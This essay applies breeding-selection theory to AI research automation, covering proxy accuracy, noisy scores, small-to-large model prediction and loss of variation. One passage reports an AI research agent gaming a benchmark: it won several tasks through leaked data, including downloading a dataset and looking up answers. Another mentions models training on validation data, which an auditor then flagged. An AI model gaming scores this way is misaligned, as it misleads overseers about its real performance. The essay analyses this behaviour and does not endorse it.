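The argument depends on symmetry, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss how it could fail. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much may grow hardly any more. They doubt that labs have reached such a limit today, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either compute or labour useless. That makes a sudden limit less likely, but the factor of 20 is still a guess. Breeding gives some reason for caution, since maize breeders gained little from extra rounds of selection without field tests.

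Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to get better evidence. The most convincing method would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but this is expensive. Using AI agents as the labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

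## How well do small experiments predict what matters?

Gain is proportional to accuracy (r), so raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases gain by a fifth. Adding candidates raises selection intensity (i) only slowly. A lab that already runs thousands of small experiments may therefore gain more by making them predict full-scale results more accurately than by running more of them.

### What a better score is worth

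Suppose a lab tests 1,000 candidates and keeps only the best. If scores and true values follow bell curves, i is 3.24, so the expected gain is 1.62σ at an accuracy of 0.5 and 1.94σ at an accuracy of 0.6. To gain 1.94σ with the old score, the lab would need an i of 3.89, which takes about 11,700 candidates, or nearly twelve times as many. The exchange rate is far steeper when the score is poor to begin with:

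| Rise in accuracy | Rise in gain | Candidates needed for the same rise, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20% | 11,700 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 12.5% | 4,500 |

As the search grows, a given improvement in accuracy also replaces a larger multiple of extra tests. With only 10 candidates, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as doubling the number of candidates. That multiple rises as AI agents make it easier to test more candidates.

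This argument is weaker if effects have heavy tails, because the number of candidates then matters much more. For example, if the chance of an effect larger than x falls as 1/x², 44% more candidates are enough to raise the best true value by a fifth.

When a team keeps every change that passes its test, accuracy can matter more than the plain equation suggests. The average kept edit then has an effect of m + i × r × σ, where m, the effect of the average edit, is probably negative. In an invented example, m is −0.5σ and the team keeps the top 2.9% of edits, so i is 2.29. The average kept edit gains 0.65σ at an accuracy of 0.5 and 0.87σ at 0.6, about 35% more. Below an accuracy of 0.22, the kept edits do harm on average, so running more tests makes the program worse faster.

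A small experiment can mislead because it is noisy or because it measures something other than the real goal. The formula for a stand-in trait accounts for both by multiplying the square root of heritability, which is lower when measurements are noisy, by the genetic correlation between the trait and the goal. With a heritability of 0.5 and a genetic correlation of 0.7, r is √0.5 × 0.7, or 0.49. Repeating the measurement can raise r towards 0.7 but never above it.

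### Drug screening became faster and less productive

Drug companies have already tried greatly increasing the number of candidates, as *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

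Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery closely resembles the breeder's. Every candidate has a score in some screening test and a true clinical value. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them, which they call predictive validity, is the same quantity as r. The company takes forward the candidates that score above a cut-off. Scannell and Bosley then calculate what share of the chosen candidates would really succeed, whereas a breeder would calculate the average gain.

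They ran the model with one good candidate in 100 and again with one in 100,000. Over much of the range, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the success rate more than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, increasing the number of candidates by even several powers of ten hardly helped. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 too small to distinguish from experimental noise, but a tenfold rise in throughput a major advance.

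Adding more stages of testing is a poor substitute for a good test. Suppose a tenth of drug candidates are good and each test has a cut-off that a tenth of all candidates would pass. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients, a developer would screen 14 candidates for each good drug found. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, the developer would screen 70. A second test can even lower the success rate if it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with results in patients. An AI team runs the same risk when it confirms its findings on a second benchmark much like the first.

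Scannell and Bosley suggest that validity fell while everything else improved because the best disease models soon stop being needed. A laboratory test that predicts well what will happen in patients soon leads to good drugs, which leave little reason to keep working on that disease. Research moves to diseases whose models predict badly, and people keep using those models because they have nothing better. Managers may have made things worse, because throughput is easy to measure and report, whereas the validity of a new test is an educated guess at best.

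This is a hypothesis, and nobody measured the correlations of the tests that companies were using in 1960 or 1990. It fits some of the history. Early drug research often meant trying compounds on patients, which was slow and badly controlled but measured almost exactly the right thing. New drug approvals also increased from about 2012, and Scannell and Bosley attribute this to better models of rare diseases and of particular cancers with simple genetic causes. A later review, *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), argues that companies still do too little to manage validity, partly because they can hardly measure it until a project succeeds or fails years later.

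AI labs can check their small experiments against later results sooner than drug companies can, because training a larger model takes weeks or months and a clinical programme takes years. A lab could therefore measure the r of its small experiments if it wanted to. But the number of experiments run per week is as easy to report to management in an AI lab as in a drug company.

### When the score is noisy

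The best evidence on noise in AI research loops comes from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The benchmark MLE-bench tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests. During a run, the agent compares its attempts by a validation score, calculated from data it has. Afterwards, the benchmark calculates a test score from data withheld from the agent.

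*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, starts from an earlier finding that choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. No contestant could do this in a real contest, but it shows that the agents had often already produced a better entry and failed to pick it.

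Earlier work had also found that entries got worse when agents searched for longer. Researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the agents tailored their entries to quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise instead. In the earlier systems, each agent split the data its own way and reported its own score, so a mediocre entry could win through a lucky split. A bug could also produce a perfect score, which no real improvement could beat.

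A remedy called hidden consistent evaluation sets aside 20% of the training data before the search begins. Half of that data is used to rank entries during the search, and the other half to choose which one to submit. The agents never see the answers for either half. A separate program scores every entry on the same data and returns only the result to the agent.

They then removed one part of the system at a time. The figures are average percentile ranks on 30 contests, where 100 would mean finishing first every time. Each has a standard error of about 4 points.

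| Version of the system | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight chips | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four chips | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One chip | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents score their own entries | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Every attempt starts from scratch | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents write each entry in one go, without debugging | 68.6 | 73.7 |

Taking away seven of the eight chips and taking away the hidden evaluation each lowered the 24-hour result to 56.8. On these contests, then, a dependable score was worth about as much as eight times the computing power. After 72 hours it was worth more. Agents that scored their own entries gained nothing from the extra two days, while the full system gained 4.2 points and the single-chip version 6.7. Scannell and Bosley's model predicts the same pattern, in which more throughput adds little to a poor test. (The text of the AIRA2 paper puts the benefit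 of hidden evaluation at 13.0 and 18.4 points, a little less than the 15.0 and 19.7 in its results table.)

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested the overfitting explanation. If the agents had been memorising quirks of the search data, entries chosen on that data should have done worse on the test data as the search went on. Instead, the entries kept improving, and choosing them on the untouched half made little difference. The conclusion that noise caused the earlier decline seems sound for searches of this length, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that real overfitting may appear once agents have more compute.

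Breeders deal with the same problem by growing all their lines in the same field, so that a wet summer or a patch of good soil helps every line and distorts the ranking less. The experiment can't show how much each part of the protocol contributed, though, because it used hidden answers, outside scoring and fixed data together.

### From small models to large ones

In a Kaggle contest, the validation and test data are drawn from the same distribution, so a better measurement solves most of the problem of predicting test results. But a small language model differs from a large one, so even a perfect measurement of the small model may give the wrong answer about the large one.

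Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often this happens when labs choose training data. They prepared 25 data recipes, each a different collection of text or a different way of filtering one. On each recipe they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with three random starts for each size. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, judging by ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better recipe about 80% of the time.

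It is possible to turn that figure into a breeder's accuracy. If scores and true values follow bell curves,

share of pairs ranked correctly = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

and 80% corresponds to an r of 0.81. That is close to the 0.85 that Canadian breeders get from the DNA of a young bull. The small runs are also cheap. Magnusson and colleagues gave every model 100 tokens (pieces of words) of text per parameter, so compute rises with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a full one.

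With the *DataDecide* figures, small runs on their own do better than full-size runs. In the last section's invented example, where small runs had an accuracy of 0.5, they did worse. With the same compute as in that example, enough for 100 full-size runs, a lab could test about 4,400 recipes in small runs. The expected gain would be 2.95σ, compared with 2.51σ from the full-size runs. This assumes that the lab can come up with 4,400 recipes that differ as much as the original 25.

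That assumption matters because accuracy depends on how much the candidates differ. The 25 recipes included some quite poor ones, which are easy to spot. A team choosing among its best recipes has a harder job, as do cattle breeders comparing elite bulls. If the true spread among those recipes were half as wide as among the 25 and the noise were the same, r would fall from 0.81 to 0.57, and the small runs would rank only 69% of pairs correctly.

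Magnusson and colleagues find that how predictable a benchmark is depends largely on the same two quantities that determine heritability: how much scores differ between recipes and how much they vary between identical runs. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is predictable at small scale because its scores vary little between identical runs. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, is predictable because the recipes differ so much on it, and it gives usable rankings with 100,000 times less compute than some other benchmarks need. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the small models were barely better than chance.

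Changing the measurement can help as much as changing the benchmark. A small model gets almost every programming problem wrong, so counting its right answers is no use for comparing training data. But the probability it assigns to the right answer still varies with the data. When Magnusson and colleagues used that probability as the score, the accuracy of their predictions on two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. On several benchmarks, accuracy passed 80% with 0.01% of the full compute. The new score did not improve predictions on two mathematics benchmarks, and as the test models approach full size, counting right answers becomes the better guide.

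Ranking recipes at one small size can't show whether one recipe will overtake another as models grow. Labs often try to account for this by training models of several sizes and extending the trend. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of that method and found none that beat ranking at one size for the same compute. Either overtaking rarely changed the winner, or the fitted curves were too noisy to detect it.

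Small experiments predict the benefit of some other kinds of change less well. The last section put the modern Transformer at 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM network, but Gundlach and colleagues show that this figure holds only for very small models. When they compared the two designs at a stricter standard, which takes larger models to reach, the Transformer was 29 times as efficient. Extending the trend to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a figure of about 77 times. Most of the other changes they tested, including a better optimiser, gave about the same benefit at every size.

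A lab running only small experiments would still have picked the Transformer, which was ahead from the start, but it wouldn't have known how large the improvement was. The other large improvement in their history would have been easier to miss. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. Later researchers traced the rule's errors partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had used. The old rule and its 2022 replacement are about equally efficient within the range Kaplan tested, and diverge only for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7, though they don't know how many developers had followed the old rule.

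Researchers disagree about how much of past progress was like this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It considered whether some algorithms improve faster with scale, and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 10 with the changes they tested on small models, and attributed most of the rest to the two changes whose gains grow with scale. Their case against trusting small experiments is itself extrapolated from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters.

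The most harmful changes help a small model and hurt a large one. Halving the batch size, the best edit in one autoresearch session, was probably such a change, since nanochat's larger model had needed a larger batch. The data recipes suggest an r of around 0.8 over a modest increase in model size. For settings that depend directly on model size, such as batch size, r could be close to zero or negative.

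### Predicting a result before running the test

Cattle breeders made their largest gain by scoring calves before the calves had any performance to measure. The nearest equivalent in AI research would be a model that could predict the result of a proposed experiment.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models predict the results of experiments, using 1,173 experiments that people and AI models had already run on four research tasks. Each tested model read an experiment's description, along with the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and predicted the new score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next in that run. Predicting the last score again gives an error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. They also repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each and found that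 even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because identical experiments don't give identical results.

The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, or a little over 40% if the gap is measured from the stronger of the two simple rules. Progress has been slow, at about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030.

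These errors can't be converted into an r, because they measure how far off each forecast is, while a breeder cares about ranking. The task also differs from scoring a newborn calf, because the model already has the results of the most closely related experiments. Still, AI forecasts don't yet seem able to replace many experiments. A rough forecast is useful for deciding which experiments to run first, and it uses none of the lab's experimental compute.

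Forecasting is one part of what Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Their main test covers eight AI research tasks. The model decides what to try, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and each attempt has 40 hours on a single chip. At least two human experts tried each task, and the model is compared with the best expert attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this compute advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

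The 2.3 combines several of the equation's terms, since a model can save compute by proposing better candidates, reading results more accurately, or abandoning a bad run early. The transcripts suggest that reading results is a weak point. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. A breeder who never estimated heritability would make the same mistake, crediting a cow's genes for a high milk yield that came from a good season.

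Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to isolating r in one experiment, where they hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks so that the model had to invent its own measure of progress, as researchers usually do. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Opus 5.0 tended to build its own test from public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on part of its training data, and those results often predicted the hidden score badly.

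So losing a reliable score cut efficiency by about half, roughly what a lab would lose by giving up half its experimental compute. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the scoring rule while they worked. But the models would probably do worse in a real lab than on the ordinary tasks, which have quick and clean scores.

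Judging which projects are worth starting is harder to test. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The labels record which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with them 77% of the time. Nobody ran the projects to see which worked, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the researchers' mistakes.

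### Why predictions go out of date

A DNA score has to be re-estimated as generations pass. Most markers don't affect milk but lie near a gene that does, so a calf that inherits the marker usually inherits the gene too. But when a cow forms an egg, her two copies of each chromosome swap sections, and sometimes the break falls between the marker and the gene. If this happens in 1% of eggs and sperm, the association keeps 90% of its strength after ten generations, compared with 35% if it happens in 10%. The score becomes less accurate because the statistical model still gives the marker its original weight.

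Shorter cycles make this happen in fewer years. Ten generations of US Holsteins used to take about 55 years and now take 22. Breeders therefore need new records sooner. Wiggans and Carrillo report that the council running the US evaluations pays for records and charges lower fees to those who contribute them. Adding more old animals to the data now does little to improve the predictions, but adding young ones still helps. Researchers are also looking for markers closer to the genes, or for the genes themselves, because predictions based on them would stay accurate longer.

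Programs are copied whole, so AI proxies don't decay in this way. They can still go out of date, because full-scale runs keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a lab that tested ideas at 1% of full scale and never enlarged its test runs would be testing at about 0.015% three years later. In *DataDecide*, the share of correct choices fell steadily as the test runs used a smaller fraction of the full compute, so the lab's r would probably fall too.

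Public benchmarks also become less informative as their answers spread. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave their system a set of programming problems, it built its entries on an existing coding model that had probably been trained on those problems. A high score was therefore less meaningful than when the benchmark was new.

Nobody appears to have followed one fixed proxy through several generations of large models, as the maize breeders did with their DNA scores over three rounds of selection, so we don't know how fast AI proxies decay. The maize experiments suggest that forecasters shouldn't assume r stays constant.

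### Traits that nobody scores

A score can also predict its own target very well and leave out something else that matters. Breeders can calculate what happens to the missing trait. Call the selected trait X and the neglected one Y, and let c be the genetic correlation between them. One round of selection makes the true value of X rise by i × r × σ_X. For every unit that X rises, Y is expected to change by c × σ_Y / σ_X. Multiplying the two gives

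change in Y per round = i × r × c × σ_Y

which breeders call the correlated response. If c is negative, Y gets worse, and a shorter cycle speeds up the damage. An invented scheme with i = 1.76, r = 0.9 and c = −0.3 would lower Y by nearly half a standard deviation in every round.

*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average milk yield of Holstein cows in the United States rose from 6,309 kg a year in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004, an increase of 79%. Over the same 40 years, the time cows took to conceive increased by about 30 days.

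Farming changed a lot in that time, so richer feed or larger herds might have been to blame. The University of Minnesota could check this because, since 1964, it had kept one group of Holsteins without any selection alongside another that it bred for milk, in the same barns and under the same management. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected cows, while the selected cows followed the national trend in both.

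Ma and colleagues then compared the DNA of the two kinds of cattle. Selection had changed about 40% of the genome, including regions with 198 genes known to play a role in fertility. In those regions, the variants that raised milk yield were more likely than elsewhere to lower fertility. They conclude that variants that harm fertility spread partly because they were close to variants that raise milk yield, so breeders selected both at once.

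A delay of 30 days over 40 years averages less than one day a year, far too little for a farmer to notice in his own herd. Official evaluations didn't include fertility until 2003, so for most of the period a breeder could pick a bull whose daughters gave excellent milk without having any figure for their fertility.

The remedy is a selection index, which gives each trait a weight according to its value and ranks candidates by the weighted sum:

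index = w₁ × (predicted value of trait 1) + w₂ × (predicted value of trait 2) + …

Protecting a second trait can take little away from the gain in the first. Suppose breeders can measure both milk and fertility perfectly, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation c between them is −0.3. Selecting on milk alone raises milk by i, the selection intensity, and lowers fertility by 0.3i. Giving fertility a weight of 0.3, against 1 for milk, stops its decline and keeps 95% of the gain in milk. A weight of 0.5 keeps 87% of the milk gain and raises fertility by 0.21i. In general, holding the second trait constant keeps a share √(1 − c²) of the gain in the first. With c at −0.8 that share is only 60%, so the loss is large only when the two traits conflict strongly. In practice fertility is hard to measure, which makes the index less efficient than this.

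Wiggans and Carrillo report that the US system now evaluates more than 50 traits. The 2021 revision of net merit added how efficiently cows use their feed, whether heifers survive to their first calving, and how early they calve. Farmers who sell milk for cheese or keep their cows on pasture can use indexes with different weights. Each addition requires somebody to notice that a trait matters and then collect records of it, which took decades for fertility.

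AI research has a documented parallel. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their system on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research problems, where it beat the best published result on 11. When they read all the code, they found that six of the wins were legitimate and five depended on leaked data or other shortcuts. On a set of questions about company finances, the system had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the answers and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78. The score measured only whether answers were correct, not how the system got them, so a search that favoured high scores also favoured cheating wherever it was possible.

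Breeders use a method called independent culling, which rejects any animal that falls below a minimum on one trait, whatever its other merits. This handles cheating better than a weighted index, in which a high enough score could still make up for breaking the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn used a similar method in *TasteVal*. An AI auditor examined every submission for forbidden methods, people checked the ones it flagged, and any submission that had broken the rules was replaced by the best rule-abiding one from the same run. The most common violation was training on the validation data. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the four leading models, which may reflect careful instructions and task design as much as the models' own tendencies.

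## Does the supply of useful variation run out?

Selection uses up some of the variation (σ) it depends on. In breeding programmes this can cut the gain by about a quarter within a few rounds, but gain has then often continued for decades, and in one case for more than a century. Programmes with few parents use up their variation sooner, and a shorter cycle means they do so in fewer years. AI agents that work on a single computer program have a different problem, because all their variation has to come from new ideas and language models tend to repeat themselves.

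### Selection makes the parents alike

If a breeder keeps the top 5% of candidates, the parents' scores are all bunched above the cut-off. The share of the variance in scores that disappears is

k = i × (i − x)

where x is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average. For the top 5%, i is 2.06 and x is 1.64, so k is 0.86 and the parents have only 14% of the original variance. Their offspring vary more than that, because each one inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If V₀ is the variance of scores before selection began and V is the variance now,

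V in the next round = ½ × (1 − k) × V + ½ × V₀

Selection has reduced the first half, which is variation between families, but not the second, which is variation among siblings. After about three rounds, V settles at V₀ / (1 + k), or 54% of its original value. Each round's gain is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so it settles at √0.54, or 73%, of the first round's gain.

Geneticists call this the Bulmer effect. *Response to genomic selection* (Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma, 2012) shows that the 27% loss is the same however accurate the DNA scores are. Both accuracy (r) and σ fall. In the paper's example, r drops from 0.8 to 0.70 and σ by 16%.

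Breeders who select on each animal's own measurement lose less, because their choices depend partly on luck, which keeps the parents more varied. At a heritability of 0.25, the loss is 14% and the measurement has an accuracy of 0.5. If a DNA score had the same accuracy, the two methods would gain equally in the first round, but a few rounds later selection on the animal's own measurement would gain 18% more per round. A one-round trial would therefore make the DNA score look better than it is.

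The effect also appears in real flocks. Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020), in *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, found that genetic variance among the females of a dairy sheep breed had fallen by about 13%. They attribute 10% to the Bulmer effect and 3% to the limited number of parents. If breeders stopped selecting, most of the 10% would come back within a few generations, but the 3% would not.

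### Robertson's limit

When a flock has few parents, the next generation loses some gene variants by chance, good ones as well as bad. The effective number of parents, Nₑ, measures how fast this happens. It is the number of equally contributing parents that would lose variation at the same rate as the actual population. A herd of thousands of cows bred to a few bulls has a small Nₑ.

Chance removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of the genetic variance in each round. If scores are noisy, a fall in variance lowers r as well as σ, and gain shrinks in proportion to the variance. Call the first round's gain g. The total gain over all future rounds is then

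g × [1 + (1 − 1/(2Nₑ)) + (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))² + …] = 2Nₑ × g

Alan Robertson published this limit in 1960. It covers only gains from the variation present at the start. Half of the total gain comes in about the first 1.4Nₑ rounds.

*Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* compares the same theory with selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies. The formula needs only Nₑ and the first round's gain, yet it fits the results well. Gains over 50 generations were about 10–20% below the prediction, probably because selection quickly uses up the genes with large effects.

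Two invented programmes show what the limit means for a fast cycle. The fast programme has an Nₑ of 10, completes a round every year and gains 1 unit in its first round. The slow one has an Nₑ of 50, takes two years per round and gains only 0.8 units in its first round because it selects less strictly.

| Years | Total gain, fast programme | Total gain, slow programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
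| 20 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 17.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 31.6 |
| Limit | 20 | 80 |

The fast programme starts with 2.5 times the slow programme's yearly gain and stays ahead for about 53 years, but its final total gain is a quarter as large. Which programme is better depends on how long the breeder expects to use the same stock and methods.

Extra candidates also add more gain over a long programme than in a single round. The paper on evolutionary computation shows that the largest possible total gain grows with the square root of the total number of candidates across all rounds. A hundred times as many candidates could yield ten times the total gain, if the breeder uses them to keep more parents for more rounds. In a single round, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the gain by only about 1.5.

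### What simulations of faster cycles find

Jannink (2010), in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, simulated 20 growing seasons of breeding from the DNA of 192 barley lines. In every round the breeder kept 20 of 200 candidates. A round took two seasons if the breeder selected after a field trial, or one if the breeder selected on DNA alone. The faster scheme gained more at first but had almost stopped improving after about 12 rounds, whether or not it started with a large set of field records. The slower schemes were still improving at the end.

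The fast scheme lost many good variants that were rare at the start, because the breeder selected on markers that tracked them poorly. Inbreeding per season was also much higher, since the scheme went through twice as many rounds. Jannink's remedy, giving extra weight to favourable markers that were still rare, raised the final gain by 14–28% and hardly reduced the early gain. When he changed his assumptions about which genes had large effects, the benefit fell to 10–15%.

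Later simulations differ on how much such protection helps. *Upweighting rare favourable alleles increases long-term genetic gain in genomic selection programs* (2015) reports up to 30.8% more long-term gain. *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values* (2026) finds only 1.6% more after 50 generations, and the protected population doesn't catch up until generation 25. In *Genomic selection strategies and their potential to maintain rare alleles* (2026), Schrauf, Vandenplas and colleagues simulated 1,000 animals over 50 generations. Choosing the highest scores gave the fastest early gain, and the best protective scheme overtook it between generations 20 and 24. Another scheme, which they designed specifically to stop rare variants from disappearing, did no better than choosing the highest scores.

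At 2.2 years a generation, 20 to 24 generations of US Holsteins would take 44 to 53 years. A breeding company that has to sell semen next year has little reason to wait that long for a gain of a few per cent.

### Records that kept going

The longest test began in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois started selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that by 2005 the university had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein without reaching a limit in either. The table combines early figures from *Illinois chemical strains* with later ones from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize*.

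| Line | 1896 | 1947 | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | 13.5% | 20% |
| High protein | 10.9% | 19.2% | 32% |
| Low oil | 4.7% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Low protein | 10.9% | 5.1% | 4% |

Oil rose somewhat more slowly in the second half of the century than in the first, and protein rose faster, without anyone bringing in new plants.

The low lines stopped responding to selection while they still had variation. In 1948, after 48 generations, the Illinois breeders began selecting some plants from each line in the opposite direction, and *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that the low lines responded rapidly. The low-oil line had stopped because its oil content was too low to measure well, and the low-protein line had stopped because of the plant's physiology. Similarly, when AI systems already score 99% on a benchmark, further gains barely raise the score, even if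 candidates still differ.

One reason the high lines kept responding to selection for so long is that no single gene had a large effect. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. When a trait depends on many genes with small effects, selection changes each variant's frequency slowly. Variants that were rare at first also add variation as they become common, partly replacing what selection uses up elsewhere in the genome.

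Mutation supplies the rest. Hill puts the new variation at about 0.1% of heritability per generation, which builds up in a large population. If no mutations were harmful, an Nₑ of 250 would be enough to maintain a heritability of one third indefinitely. Many are harmful, so the heritability actually maintained is lower. Occasionally a single mutation makes a visible difference. *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* describes a line selected for high weight over 53 generations, in which a mutation with a large effect probably appeared between generations 40 and 45.

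Broilers (commercial meat chickens) have improved even more. Hill reports trials that raised a 1957 strain alongside modern birds. At eight weeks the 1957 birds weighed about 0.8 kg, the 1991 birds 3.11 kg and the 2001 birds 3.95 kg, and genetics explained at least 80% of the difference. The gain averaged 68 g a year up to 1991 and about 82 g a year over the next decade, so it wasn't slowing down. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (Tallentire, Leinonen and Kyriazakis, 2018) predicts that it will. The paper models how much energy a bird can eat and how it uses that energy, and concludes that the remaining room for greater efficiency is minimal compared with past progress. The bird's body sets this predicted limit, so progress could stop even in a flock with plenty of genetic variation.

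Some populations do stop improving early. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* found almost no response in fruit flies after generation 25. Such a stall need not mean that variation has run out. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* mentions mouse experiments that stalled after 20–25 generations, possibly because natural selection opposed the breeders' selection. The Longshanks mice, bred for longer shinbones from only 14–16 pairs per generation, were still improving steadily at generation 17.

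### How much variation are Holsteins losing?

*Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* finds that inbreeding in North American Holsteins, measured from DNA, rose by about 0.1 percentage points a year before 2010 and 0.5 afterwards. The later rate was 0.3 when measured from pedigrees. Inbreeding also sped up in French Holsteins.

A simulation in the same paper separates the effect of the DNA score from the effect of the faster cycle. After 60 generations, animals selected on DNA scores were 41% inbred, compared with 55% for those selected on pedigree and performance records, so the DNA score preserved more diversity per generation. But if the DNA score also halves the generation interval, the older method completes only 30 generations in the same time, and after 30 generations it had produced inbreeding of only 25%.

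The real herd did worse than this simulation suggests. Parents averaged about 5 years old before the change and 3 after it, so inbreeding per generation rose from about 0.5% to 1.5% by DNA, or 0.9% by pedigree. Nₑ is roughly 1 divided by twice that rate, so it fell from about 100 to between 33 and 56. By Robertson's formula, the existing variation could then yield a total of 67 to 111 times today's gain per round, instead of 200 times. Even at an Nₑ of 33, breeders would need about 46 generations, or nearly 140 years, to use up half of that variation. This rough calculation suggests that σ will not limit Holstein breeding any time soon.

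Inbreeding may do harm sooner than that, because harmful variants do most of their damage in animals that inherit two copies. *Genetic parameters and pedigree–based selective breeding outcomes for productivity traits* describes a commercial black soldier fly programme in which larvae seemed to be getting heavier until their growth worsened at the same time as inbreeding rose.

Selecting animals by their DNA does not have to reduce diversity. *Trends in genetic diversity and the effect of inbreeding* reports that pedigree estimates of effective population size (Nₑ) in American Angus beef cattle rose from 71 to 183 for sires and from 41 to 315 for dams, though part of the rise may come from changes in which cows farmers chose to test. For Dutch-Flemish Holsteins, however, *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* cites inbreeding rates of 1.8–2.8% per generation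 after 2010, even higher than in North America.

### Where does an AI experiment loop get its variation?

An agent that keeps improving one program has no stored variation to use up. Its new proposals play the part of mutation in breeding, so Robertson's limit doesn't apply directly. Keeping only one parent program loses little if rejected edits are logged and the agent can retry them later. How much the proposals differ matters more than how many parents are kept.

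Suppose the true values of any two proposals from the same model have a correlation c, because both reflect the same habits. The spread within a batch is then

σ × √(1 − c)

If c is 0.75, the spread is half what independent proposals would give, and so is the gain from picking the best one at the same accuracy. Under a bell curve, making up for this by adding candidates would require doubling the intensity, which for a 100-candidate search takes about two million candidates.

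Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 per topic. If the duplicates add nothing, picking the best of 4,000 is the same as picking the best of 200, and selection intensity (i) is 2.75 instead of 3.6.

Using several models may not solve the problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. When they asked for a metaphor about time, almost all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. The models' research ideas probably overlap too, because developers train their models on much the same text. However, writing metaphors is very different from designing experiments, and models released since 2025 may behave differently.

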